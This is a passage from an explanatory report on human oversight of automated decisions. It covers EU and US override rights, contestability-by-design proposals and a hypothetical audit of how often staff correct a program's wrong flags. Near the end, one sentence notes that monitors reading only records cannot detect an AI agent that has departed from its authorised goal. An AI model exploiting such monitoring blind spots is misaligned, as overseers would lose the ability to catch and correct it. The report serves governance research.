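In February 2025, in a case about the credit-information company Dun & Bradstreet, the same court ruled that people can ask which procedures and principles an organisation actually applied to their data. A complicated formula isn't a sufficient answer. In the mother's case, a proper answer would include the ninety-day cutoff and the arrival date the program used for the brother.

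The caseworker can't use any of this to open the payment form, because the decision isn't about her. The GDPR rules may also change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and, according to White & Case, the Parliament and Council were still negotiating them when the AI Act changes took effect.

### Protection for staff who overrule a platform

EU law protects some operators from retaliation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, and the staff who supervise the apps' decisions about them.

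Article 10 of the directive requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee automated decisions. National Law Review notes that these people must have authority "including for overriding automated decisions", and that the directive goes further than the AI Act in some respects. Article 10 also protects these people from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing this job.

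Suppose a delivery platform's fraud software suspends a courier, and a support worker finds that the address it flagged as suspicious was a hospital entrance. She writes a note and tries to restore the account, but a second program rejects her note as inconsistent with policy. The directive covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, so it probably covers the second program. If her job includes overseeing such decisions, the platform must give her the authority to overrule the program and may not discipline her for doing so. A support worker without that role may have no such protection, even if she found the same mistake.

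Article 11 gives the courier separate rights to ask for an explanation and a review by a person. The platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate him. Article 10 also requires a person to make any decision to suspend or close an account. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) points out that platforms must consult workers' representatives before they introduce such systems or change them substantially. This gives workers a chance to object to a rule before anyone loses an account because of it.

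A directive takes full effect only when each member state writes it into national law, and most states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. By late November, Human Rights Watch had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as the only three to have passed such laws. Eight, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. Lithuania also met the deadline, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), which relays reporting by EUobserver. The Hungarian site 444, in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), adds that about ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive.

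The delay matters because a worker generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. National courts must read existing law in line with it where they can, but a German support worker who loses her job over an override can't simply cite Article 10 against her employer. The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to court, which may eventually lead to fines and a statute, but too late to help her.

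### Reviewing the basis of a clinical recommendation

In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is exempt under a 2016 federal law from Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The agency advises developers to describe in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses and how it reaches its recommendations, and to show clinicians when information is missing or unexpected. It doubts that a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation in an emergency, when there is little time. It also relaxed its approach to some software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other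 conditions.

This gives the clinician no right against anyone. If she can't see the basis for a recommendation, the usual consequence is that the developer may have to meet the FDA's device requirements. The hospital can still make her get a supervisor's consent before departing from the advice.

A semantic check fits the condition only if clinicians can see how it works. A doctor would have little to review in a bare verdict of "inconsistent with guideline", and more if the check also listed the rule and the patient data behind it. A gate that rewrites the AI system's answer before she reads it is a harder problem, because she might be able to review every reason for the recommendation on her screen and never learn that the system had first suggested something else.

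### The Right to Override Act

Senator Markey's *Right to Override Act* (2025), S. 2997, would go much further than the FDA's rules. The US Senate bill covers licensed health professionals and anyone who employs or engages them, including health plans. It expressly includes people who decide on prior authorisation or coverage, so it could protect staff like naviHealth's case managers.

The bill defines an override as a decision contrary to an output of a clinical decision support system. These systems include software that learns from data and software whose algorithms follow clinical guidelines, and their outputs include an "evaluation" or "classification". A check that tests an AI summary against prescribing guidelines would therefore probably qualify as such a system, even if its rules were hand-written, but a check against a hospital's billing policy might not.

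The bill would require each employer to have a policy that lets a professional override an output "in a timely manner" if she judges this appropriate for the patient, or if the law requires it. A hard stop would be difficult to reconcile with such a policy, as would a rule that made nurses wait for a supervisor, since the bill makes the professional's own judgement decisive. Employers would also have to train staff in when and how to override, and set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers. The committee would meet at least every three months and suggest improvements, which the employer would have to review but would not have to adopt.

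Section 201 would ban adverse action against a professional for an override that complies with these rules. Adverse action includes dismissal, a more burdensome schedule, a bad performance review, and the loss of a promotion or of permission to work from home. An employer could still claim that it acted because the professional missed a target, not because of the overrides that made her miss it. For complaints to the Department of Labor, the bill uses the burden of proof from the law that protects airline whistleblowers. The worker has to show that the protected conduct contributed to the action, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without that conduct.

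The bill's private right to sue covers only its part on retaliation. A nurse who lost her job for overriding could sue, even if she had earlier agreed to go to arbitration, and a court could award up to three times her losses. Courts could also award between $5,000 and $20,000 for each violation of section 201, and between $10,000 and $100,000 for retaliation against someone who used her rights under the bill or reported a breach. A nurse who faced a hard stop and obeyed it could not sue under the bill, but she could complain to the Department of Health and Human Services, which could fine the hospital. A state attorney general could also act.

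The bill treats override records as a danger to staff, so an employer's policy would have to prohibit sharing override data about a named professional or about a group small enough that its members could be identified. Override data includes records of following the software as well as of departing from it. The ban wouldn't apply when an employer tells a patient about a decision in her care, or in legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or any breach of law. Employers could still review how well the software performs.

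The bill bans sharing the data but not collecting it, and it doesn't define "sharing". If a hospital's IT department passes one nurse's totals to her manager, that looks like the conduct the bill is meant to prevent, but the hospital might argue that data that stays within one employer hasn't been shared. The exception for legal proceedings is too narrow, because investigators could use the data only once a case had begun, and the hospital might never find the pattern of biased overrides that would justify starting one.

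The bill also would not protect anyone from a malpractice or negligence claim over care provided through an override. That is defensible, since a patient harmed by a careless override should be able to seek compensation, but professionals would still bear some of the legal risk of disagreeing with the AI.

Markey introduced the bill on 9 October 2025, and it went to the Senate's health committee the same day. LegiScan's *US SB2997* (2025) still listed it there in late August 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

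### Bills about who signs a refusal

The same deadline applies to the Doctors Not AI Act, which two Democrats and two Republicans introduced in the House on 1 September 2026. According to *Landsman Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Keep AI from Making Health Care Decisions* (Office of Congressman Greg Landsman, 2026), insurers could use AI to help process claims, but only a licensed professional with suitable expertise could refuse a claim on grounds of medical necessity, and only after independently reviewing the patient's circumstances. Patients would have a right to know if AI was involved.

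Another sponsor's summary, the Office of Congressman Tom Barrett's *Barrett Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Protect Patients From AI Insurance Denials* (2026), adds that insurers would have to put the AI's outputs in the administrative record and make the documentation available to patients. If the record included the first system's answer and the output of any AI-based check, rather than only the final, corrected answer, a patient could see where the two had disagreed.

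Arizona has already enacted a narrower requirement. According to the American Medical Association, earlier versions of the state's H.B. 2175 dealt with AI in claims decisions, but the final law simply requires a health plan's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, using independent medical judgement. One advantage of leaving out AI is that an insurer can't avoid the duty by arguing that its check isn't AI.

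All these measures protect the patient by controlling who decides. Neither sponsor's summary of the House bill mentions protection for a professional who disagrees with the software. The dispute over naviHealth is largely about what happened before a physician signed. LeadingAge's *New Bill Aims to Rein In AI-Driven MA Prior Authorization Denials* describes a separate proposal for Medicare Advantage that comes closer to addressing that problem. Physicians would have to attest that they had used independent judgement, and the government could inspect algorithms, employee practices and how often insurers' refusals were later overturned. A physician could easily sign the attestation without having used independent judgement, but inspectors who can see the length-of-stay targets could test whether it is plausible.

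### Rights on paper and in the office

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises EU institutions' use of personal data, lists mistaken assumptions about oversight in its TechDispatch *Human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). The paper doesn't interpret the law, and it covers rule-based programs as well as AI. It is still useful for testing the rights above, because several of them rest on assumptions it lists as mistaken.

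Organisations can claim that a decision isn't automated because a human supervises the system. Article 22 of the GDPR is vulnerable to this claim because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Laws that a professional's signature can satisfy are vulnerable too. Organisations can also claim that operators have the authority to decide. The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive address this claim directly by requiring organisations to give overseers authority, though under the AI Act the organisation chooses the overseers.

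The TechDispatch also warns against assuming that operators have a suitable way to override the system. Article 14 covers this for high-risk systems, but it would allow an override that takes an afternoon of paperwork. The threshold model described earlier gives a rough idea of how much this matters. With 10 units of blame and 5 of effort, the caseworker had to be 80% sure that the verdict was wrong. Suppose a ban on retaliation cuts the blame to 4 units, which come from other risks such as lawsuits. She then needs to be 74% sure. If the agency instead cuts only the effort, to 1, she needs to be 64% sure, and if it does both, 53%. On these invented figures, reducing the paperwork lowers the threshold more than banning retaliation does, and doing both lowers it much more than either alone. Only the Senate bill combines a ban on retaliation with a requirement that overrides be timely.

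The TechDispatch recommends that organisations give operators enough time for review, but neither the EU provisions above nor the Senate bill sets a minimum review time.

More authority also doesn't guarantee better decisions. The paper defines effective oversight by its results, such as preventing harm or making decisions fairer, and warns against assuming that operators know what to do or have suitable intentions. Most of the bail judges had that authority but did worse than their program would have. A law that entitles all operators to override will protect their mistakes and prejudices along with their knowledge, and the Senate bill's ban on sharing override data would make those mistakes harder to find.

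A different weakness of the affected person's rights is that she has to use them. According to the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth, very few patients appealed refusals. A mother having chemotherapy may not have the energy to request an explanation, find the ninety-day rule in it and write a reply. Even if she does and wins, the agency may correct her payment without changing the rule. Of the measures described here, only the directive's consultation duty and the Senate bill's staff committee give people a regular way to challenge a rule itself, and both allow the employer to keep the rule after hearing the objections.

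## Designs that keep operators able to disagree

An organisation can change its own software without a new law. The benefits agency could stop a verdict against the AI summary from locking the payment form, or stop team leaders from seeing who overrode what. Researchers discuss such choices as contestability by design, which means building a system so that people can challenge its outputs and rules during ordinary use.

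### Contestability by design

One source of the idea is software that scores psychotherapists. For *It's hard to argue with a computer*, Hirsch, Soma and Merced (2018) recorded 21 counsellors in mock sessions of motivational interviewing, a counselling method with well-defined techniques. A program called CORE-MI sorted what each counsellor said into behaviour the method recommends, such as open questions, and what it discourages, such as unsolicited advice. It then scored the counsellor on empathy and other qualities.

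The ten novices seemed willing to accept their scores because the program appeared objective. The eleven experienced counsellors were more likely to question a score that didn't match their own view of the session. If that holds elsewhere, the staff least able to spot a check's mistakes will also be the least likely to question it. All 21 thought the program could help with feedback and supervision, but four worried that employers would misuse it. The study recorded what a small group said after a mock session, so it can't show how they would have behaved if a manager had been reading the scores.

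In an earlier paper (2017), Hirsch's group described contestability as "humans challenging machine predictions". *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) combined that work with other research into a framework of five system features and six development practices. The features are built-in safeguards, controls that let people correct or override a decision, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that outsiders can use to inspect the whole system. The practices range from assessing harms before anyone builds the system to monitoring it after launch, and include openly debating with the people affected how the system should represent them.

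A semantic check resembles one of the framework's safeguards, in which an organisation runs its automated system's decisions through a second automated system. But in the framework, the second system belongs to someone outside the organisation, and a disagreement between the two systems can send the case to a person. At the benefits agency, a disagreement locks the form instead. The same component can therefore make a system easier or harder to contest, depending on what happens after a disagreement.

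Alfrink and colleagues call their framework preliminary. Two years later, in *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024), they wrote that researchers had evaluated little of this knowledge with practitioners.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for information that a person can use to demand that someone revoke a decision. That meaning suits the mother, who needs grounds for an appeal, but not the caseworker, who disagrees before the agency has decided anything. In *Shaping Our Tools*, Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019) write about professionals like the caseworker. They argue that good decision tools need both designs that engage people at the moment of use and governance that supports continuing criticism. An override button meets the first need, and a way to get the ninety-day rule changed meets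 the second.

### Due process at work

Elihu Gerson and Susan Leigh Star studied the underlying problem in offices long before language models. In *Analyzing Due Process in the Workplace* (1986), they argued that no formal description of work can anticipate everything that will happen, so staff continually have to reconcile the official procedure with cases that don't fit it. People in different positions also hold conflicting accounts of the same case. They used "due process" to mean gathering these accounts, weighing them and reaching a settlement that lets the job go on. The settlement is local and temporary, because the next case may upset it.

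In the brother's case, the program's account is based on dates and the caseworker's is based on two visits. A locked form settles the conflict in the program's favour before anyone has weighed the caseworker's account. Gerson and Star's argument doesn't determine which account should prevail, but it suggests asking of any design whether someone weighs the operator's account and whether the agency can reopen the settlement later.

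The table lists six designs, the route to drift that each is meant to close, and the kind of support each has.

| Design | Route to drift | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts bind the machine but only advise the person | A check on machine text starts to block the operator's decision | Tests of advisory checks on clinicians |
| An "outside these rules" answer | A gap in the rules works as a refusal | A theoretical model and a proposal |
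| Competing interpretations on screen | One reading passes for the policy | A test with teams answering questions; otherwise proposals |
| Overrides first, review afterwards | Waiting and paperwork make acceptance the default | Indirect evidence from alerts and hard stops |
| Local amendments that expire | Staff can't correct a rule set elsewhere | Argument and related proposals |
| Override records closed to line managers | Records of disagreement become measures of staff | Argument, and evidence that staff fear misuse |

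### Verdicts that bind only the machine

Software can label each sentence in a file with its author. The check could then block or rewrite sentences that a model wrote, but only attach a note to sentences that the caseworker wrote. If the check rejected the summary's statement that the brother is a visitor, she could write the same statement under her own name and pay the family. The designer could make the rules for the model as strict as they liked without limiting what she may conclude.

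*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a similar division in air-traffic control. A controller can accept, override or modify an AI recommendation, for example by adjusting the parameters of a proposed solution. Supervisors decide whether to switch the system on or off. At the benefits agency, the caseworker would decide about the brother, while a supervisor could suspend the ninety-day rule if it suddenly began rejecting hundreds of files.

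The drawback is that the caseworker's own mistakes get through. Advice alone can reduce such mistakes. Clinicians at the Penda clinics in Nairobi made fewer errors with a check they were free to ignore. But people can also follow advice too readily. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians examined MRI scans for a torn knee ligament, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. That figure doesn't measure how many errors the AI prevented, but it is a reason not to assume that people judge independently when a verdict is only advisory.

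Authorship labels can also mislead. A caseworker in a hurry could paste a rejected sentence back in under her own name, and the file would then record a human judgement that nobody had made. Asking her to add a fact the model didn't have, such as a flat in another town, would make this harder, though it would give honest caseworkers a little more work. The agency also has to keep the original summary visible so that a rewrite doesn't hide the disagreement.

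### An answer of "outside these rules"

An explicit "outside these rules" answer would go further than AWS's SATISFIABLE verdict by adding that the decision belongs to the caseworker. Like the "don't know" answer McLaughlin and Spiess suggest, it would give her no recommendation, so she couldn't be blamed for rejecting one.

*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026), a proposal for content moderation, lets a system accept the best-supported decision, accept it while preserving the different reasons for it, ask for more information, or pass the case to a person. Automation risks decisions that people have no good reason to accept, further questions cause delay, and referrals use up scarce staff time. If every case outside the rules goes to a supervisor instead of the caseworker, referral also takes away the discretion it was supposed to return to the caseworker.

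This design would not have helped the brother by itself. The ninety-day rule covers him, so the solver returns INVALID without flagging any uncertainty. Here the rule is wrong, and a program that only looks for gaps won't detect that. The designer would need a trigger that doesn't depend on the rules being right. For example, the program could attach "outside these rules" to any verdict on a subject where the policy manual lets staff make exceptions, as it does for temporary care.

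A vendor whose contract rewards accuracy could also abuse the answer, improving its figures by declaring every difficult file outside the rules. The caseworkers would then get all the hard files and no extra time for them. An agency can watch for this by reporting how often the answer appears and how long the families who receive it wait.

### Showing more than one reading

The screen could show two readings of the brother's stay instead of a verdict. One would count him as a household member because he has slept at the address for four months. The other would leave him out because he came to give temporary care, with a link to the passage in the manual that allows this exclusion. Whichever reading the caseworker chose, she would know that the policy allowed either one.

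Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, sets out a five-step procedure for decisions that are consequential or hard to reverse. People and the system list several plausible interpretations, record the assumptions and values behind each, and compare them in a document that links each interpretation to its evidence. The system can decline to rank the interpretations if the preference depends on contested values. People then choose one to act on without deleting the others, and the record names whoever authorised the choice. Razeghi calls the duty to keep unresolved differences in the record "disagreement preservation". It covers disagreements among people, between a person and an AI system, and between different personas of one system.

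The procedure is meant to prevent what Razeghi calls authority laundering, in which an organisation treats a model's output as neutral expertise although it contains value choices that nobody has debated. The paper is conceptual and reports no tests.

These designs may also have a social benefit. Wang and Kuang (2026), in *Beyond One User and One Model*, discuss teams that analyse research data together. Challenging a colleague's interpretation is risky, especially in a hierarchy, but if the software routinely raises alternatives, nobody has to be the dissenter. A new caseworker could point to the second reading on the screen, which is easier than telling her supervisor he is wrong.

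*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) provides some evidence on how people respond to disagreement between AI agents. Teams answered questions with the help of two agents. When the agents agreed, teams changed their answers more readily and were more accurate. When the agents disagreed, teams more often failed to use AI advice that would have helped them. The agents probably disagreed more on hard questions, so the visible disagreement may not have caused the whole difference. The result still suggests a trade-off in which showing disagreement makes people less likely to follow AI advice, including when they should.

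Splits can also become too common to be useful. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) compares how reliable advisers are as a group with how often users will see them disagree. Suppose three AI readers classify household members independently, and each is right 90% of the time. The majority is right on about 97% of files, but the readers split on 27%. With five readers, the majority is right on 99%, but splits rise to 41%. A caseworker who sees a disagreement on two files in five may stop reading them, for the same reasons that doctors dismiss alerts. Somebody then has to choose which splits to display, which gives the designer discretion again.

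In practice, AI readers are rarely independent. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) warns that several outputs can seem to confirm one another while repeating a shared premise, and that even generated disagreement may depend on the same model and sources. If nobody wrote down that the brother rents a flat elsewhere, none of the readings on the screen will include it. The display therefore needs room for the caseworker to add their own reading.

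More explanation is not a substitute for a way to challenge an output. Razeghi describes "false transparency", in which long rationales and dashboards look open but give the reader no way to test an assumption or dispute a threshold. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes four levels of contestability and argues that explanations get people only to the lowest two. Other evidence, such as equally good models that make different predictions, can support stronger challenges. For the mother, proof that a comparable system would have left the brother out may be more useful than a three-page explanation of how this one counted him.

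Once the caseworker has chosen, the record can keep the reading she rejected. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) does something similar in testing AI agents. It uses several AI jurors, measures the gap between their highest and lowest scores, and, if further rounds don't resolve the disagreement, keeps it as a signal for auditors. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) argues that a record of an institution's decision should also say how long a status holds, what it doesn't establish and how to challenge it. The brother's entry might say that the agency counts him as a household member until 30 June, that this doesn't establish he lives there permanently, and that objections go to the policy office. Without the statement about permanent residence, a later official could easily take the entry as proof that he had moved in.

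### Acting first, with a short list of hard stops

If a supervisor approves overrides only twice a week, a correct decision can come too late for a family that needs the money today. Alternatively, the caseworker can write a one-line reason and pay the family right away, and a reviewer can check a sample of files afterwards. Hard stops remain for a short, published list of severe harms.

An action belongs on the list if the harm is grave and hard to undo, good evidence supports the rule, and the software has access to the facts the rule depends on. A hospital might list a few lethal drug combinations, and a grid company might list switching power onto a line where a crew is working. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends placing checks before AI agents take irreversible actions. The ninety-day rule wouldn't qualify, because the agency can recover a mistaken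 payment and the software has no access to the brother's reason for coming.

Even when a stop is on the list, operators need a fast way to reach someone who can lift it. Strom's trial tested a nearly hard stop based on an unusually well-founded rule, and four patients still had to wait for drugs they needed.

Outside the list, the agency gives up hard stops, which hospitals have usually found to have a stronger effect on behaviour. Some reviews will also come too late. If the agency discovers in October that it shouldn't have paid a family in June, it must either write off the money or demand it back from a family that has spent it.

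The list can keep growing, because somebody will propose a new entry after each scandal and nobody gets credit for removing an old one. The agency can slow this by requiring every entry to specify the harm, the evidence, the official responsible and a date on which the entry lapses unless that official renews it.

Later review can also become a penalty for overriding verdicts. If reviewers read only the files with overrides, a caseworker who accepts every verdict never hears from them, while a colleague who overrides some has to defend those decisions every month. Reviewing accepted verdicts as well removes that difference and provides the data for the audit below.

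### Local amendments that expire

A caseworker who overrides the same bad rule every week is doing part of the designer's work, but she cannot change the rule itself. The agency could let her office add its own exemption, such as one for relatives who come to give temporary care, that lapses after six months. Before then, head office would have to adopt it everywhere, reject it with reasons, or extend it once. This would meet Winograd's condition that the people who do the work should help to represent it, and it would give head office a drafted rule and a count of cases instead of scattered complaints.

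A limited trial also reduces the damage from a bad amendment. If the ninety-day rule affects 500 households a year, as in the earlier illustration, a six-month trial in an office that handles a tenth of the applications would affect about 25 households.

*Living constitutions* (2026), which proposes that the principles governing AI models be written with the communities they affect, has a related way of handling disputed rules. It expects deliberation to settle most provisions, and it labels some of the others "contested". A contested provision has one or more minority wordings beside its main wording and comes up again at every scheduled review. The minority wordings are then ready-made candidates for the next version. The proposal allows the label only for good-faith disagreements that survive informed discussion, so that nobody can use it to avoid a hard decision.

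The obvious objection is that a family on one side of an office boundary gets paid while an identical family on the other side doesn't. That is tolerable for a few months where the law left a term undefined, but much harder to justify where lawmakers chose the rule. Office staff could also use their power against people they dislike, which is a reason to publish every amendment and perhaps to allow only those that widen eligibility.

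Expiry dates work badly if amendments lapse or renew by default. If an amendment lapses because nobody at head office read it, the ninety-day rule returns without anyone having defended it. If amendments renew automatically, the agency ends up with as many household rules as it has offices.

### Who can see the overrides

The designer needs to know which rules staff override and why, but doesn't need a ranking of caseworkers, so the database can limit who sees names. The person responsible for a rule would see its overrides and the reasons for them, without names. An audit unit outside the line of management would hold the names and pass questions about unclear reasons to the caseworkers. Caseworkers could see their own entries, and team leaders could see totals for groups large enough to hide individuals.

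Splitting access to the log would address the fear of workplace misuse that four of the counsellors in Hirsch and colleagues' study expressed. It is also compatible with demands for record-keeping. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) sets out questions for checking compliance with the AI Act, including how an organisation logs overrides, whether human disagreement feeds into updates of the system, and whether overseers can override outputs beyond predefined exceptions. An organisation can answer these questions without letting a team leader see who disagreed. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, use audit logs as an example of a measure that improves accountability but also creates privacy risks. Splitting access is one way to get more accountability with less privacy risk.

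A team leader who can't see individual overrides may not notice that a new colleague has misunderstood the exception for temporary care, or that a long-serving one applies it only to his neighbours. The audit unit has to look for such patterns itself, and it needs written rules for when it may identify an operator and pass the name on. Without them, it may send every unusual total to management, and the records won't be confidential in practice. In an office of four, the team leader will probably guess who made an override even without seeing the records.

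### An audit for drift

None of these designs guarantees that staff will use their freedom to disagree. An agency can find out whether they do by checking how many of the program's mistakes they correct. The figures below are hypothetical.

In three months, the check flags 600 cases. Caseworkers override 60 of the flags and accept 540. An auditor takes all 60 overrides and a random sample of 100 accepted flags, mixes them, and removes the program's verdict and the caseworker's response. Reviewers with authority over the policy then decide each case afresh. They find that 45 of the 60 overrides were right and that 20 of the 100 accepted flags were wrong.

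If the sample is typical, about 108 of the 540 accepted flags were wrong. Together with the 45 that caseworkers corrected, that makes about 153 wrong flags. With R for the correct overrides, A for the accepted flags and w for the share of accepted flags that the sample finds wrong,

share of wrong flags corrected = R / (R + A·w) = 45 / (45 + 540 × 0.20) ≈ 29%

With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. Even at the top of that range, staff let most of the program's mistakes stand.

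The override rate, which is 10% here, can't show this. In the table, the 60 overrides, 45 of them right, stay the same, and only what the reviewers find among the accepted flags changes.

| Override rate | Accepted flags found wrong, per 100 | Wrong flags in all | Share that staff corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | about 56 | 81% |
| 10% | 20 | about 153 | 29% |
| 10% | 40 | about 261 | 17% |

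A low override rate reflects a good program and alert staff in the top row, but a bad program that staff have mostly stopped resisting in the bottom row. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends monitoring override rates, and would treat an official who never overrides as evidence that human oversight isn't meaningful. A complete lack of overrides is a fair reason to look more closely, but an official with an excellent program might have nothing to override. The article also suggests random audits of how people respond to recommendations, which comes closer to what an agency needs.

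Audit reviewers who read only the file will miss the flat in the other town, just as the program did, and will count a wrong flag as right. Li and colleagues prove a similar limit for monitors of AI systems. If two runs leave identical records but only one has departed from its authorised goal, a monitor that reads only the record can't distinguish them, and adding more monitors of the same kind doesn't help. Some of the 160 reviews therefore need information from outside the file, for example from a telephone call to the family. Someone other than the reviewer should gather it in the same way for both groups, because a caseworker's note about the flat would reveal that she had overridden the flag.

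The audit also misses unflagged cases, including errors the check didn't catch and files that staff worded to avoid a flag, perhaps by recording a later arrival date for the brother. Auditing a sample of unflagged files would help find both.

A figure of 29% doesn't show the cause, which may be that the caseworkers are overloaded, too trusting or afraid of their team leader. It also isn't drift if the agency openly decided that verdicts should bind. But if the agency still calls the check advisory, and the share has fallen from 60% to 29% in a year, the program's verdicts now determine far more than anyone agreed to.

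### Other signs

An agency can list every change to a rule, threshold or menu and note who asked for it, without having to judge individual cases. Suppose caseworkers asked for 12 of the 20 changes in the first year and 1 of 20 in the third, and the vendor and head office asked for the rest. The rules may have improved, but if the audit still finds many wrong flags, staff have more likely given up or lost their access.

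Another useful measure is the share of rules contested by staff that the agency later amends. There is no correct share, since some complaints are mistaken. But if the share is near zero while reviewers keep finding that overrides were right, valid objections are not changing the rules. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) asks for visible paths from individual challenges to changes in policy, and this measure shows whether such a path exists. The agency should also check that the amendments last, because *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of efforts to challenge AI systems, found that success is often partial, reversible or limited in scope.

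The agency's monthly report can describe the 60 overrides as 45 faults found in the check and 15 mistakes by staff, or as 60 deviations by staff. If the agency used to count the machine's errors and starts counting how often staff depart from the machine, the check has become a check on staff, even if nobody has changed its code.

### Bad overrides

The strongest objection to these designs is that they let bad overrides through. In the illustration, 15 of the 60 overrides were wrong, so 15 families received money that the policy didn't allow. A hard stop would have prevented those payments, and the bail judges' record suggests that wrong overrides can outnumber correct ones.

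The same audit shows whether they do. A hard stop would also have blocked the 45 correct overrides, so allowing overrides was worthwhile unless a wrong payment does more than three times as much harm as a wrong refusal. If the reviewers had found 15 right and 45 wrong, allowing overrides would have been justified only if a wrong refusal did at least three times as much harm as a wrong payment.

The answer can also differ from rule to rule. Suppose 12 of the overrides concerned income calculations and only 2 of those were right, while 48 concerned household membership and 43 were right. Once it had more than a dozen income cases to go on, the agency could consider binding staff on income while leaving them free to decide who belongs to a household. It would also have to address the 108 wrong flags that staff accepted. These outnumber the wrong overrides by about seven to one, and the agency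 would not have found them by reviewing only overrides.
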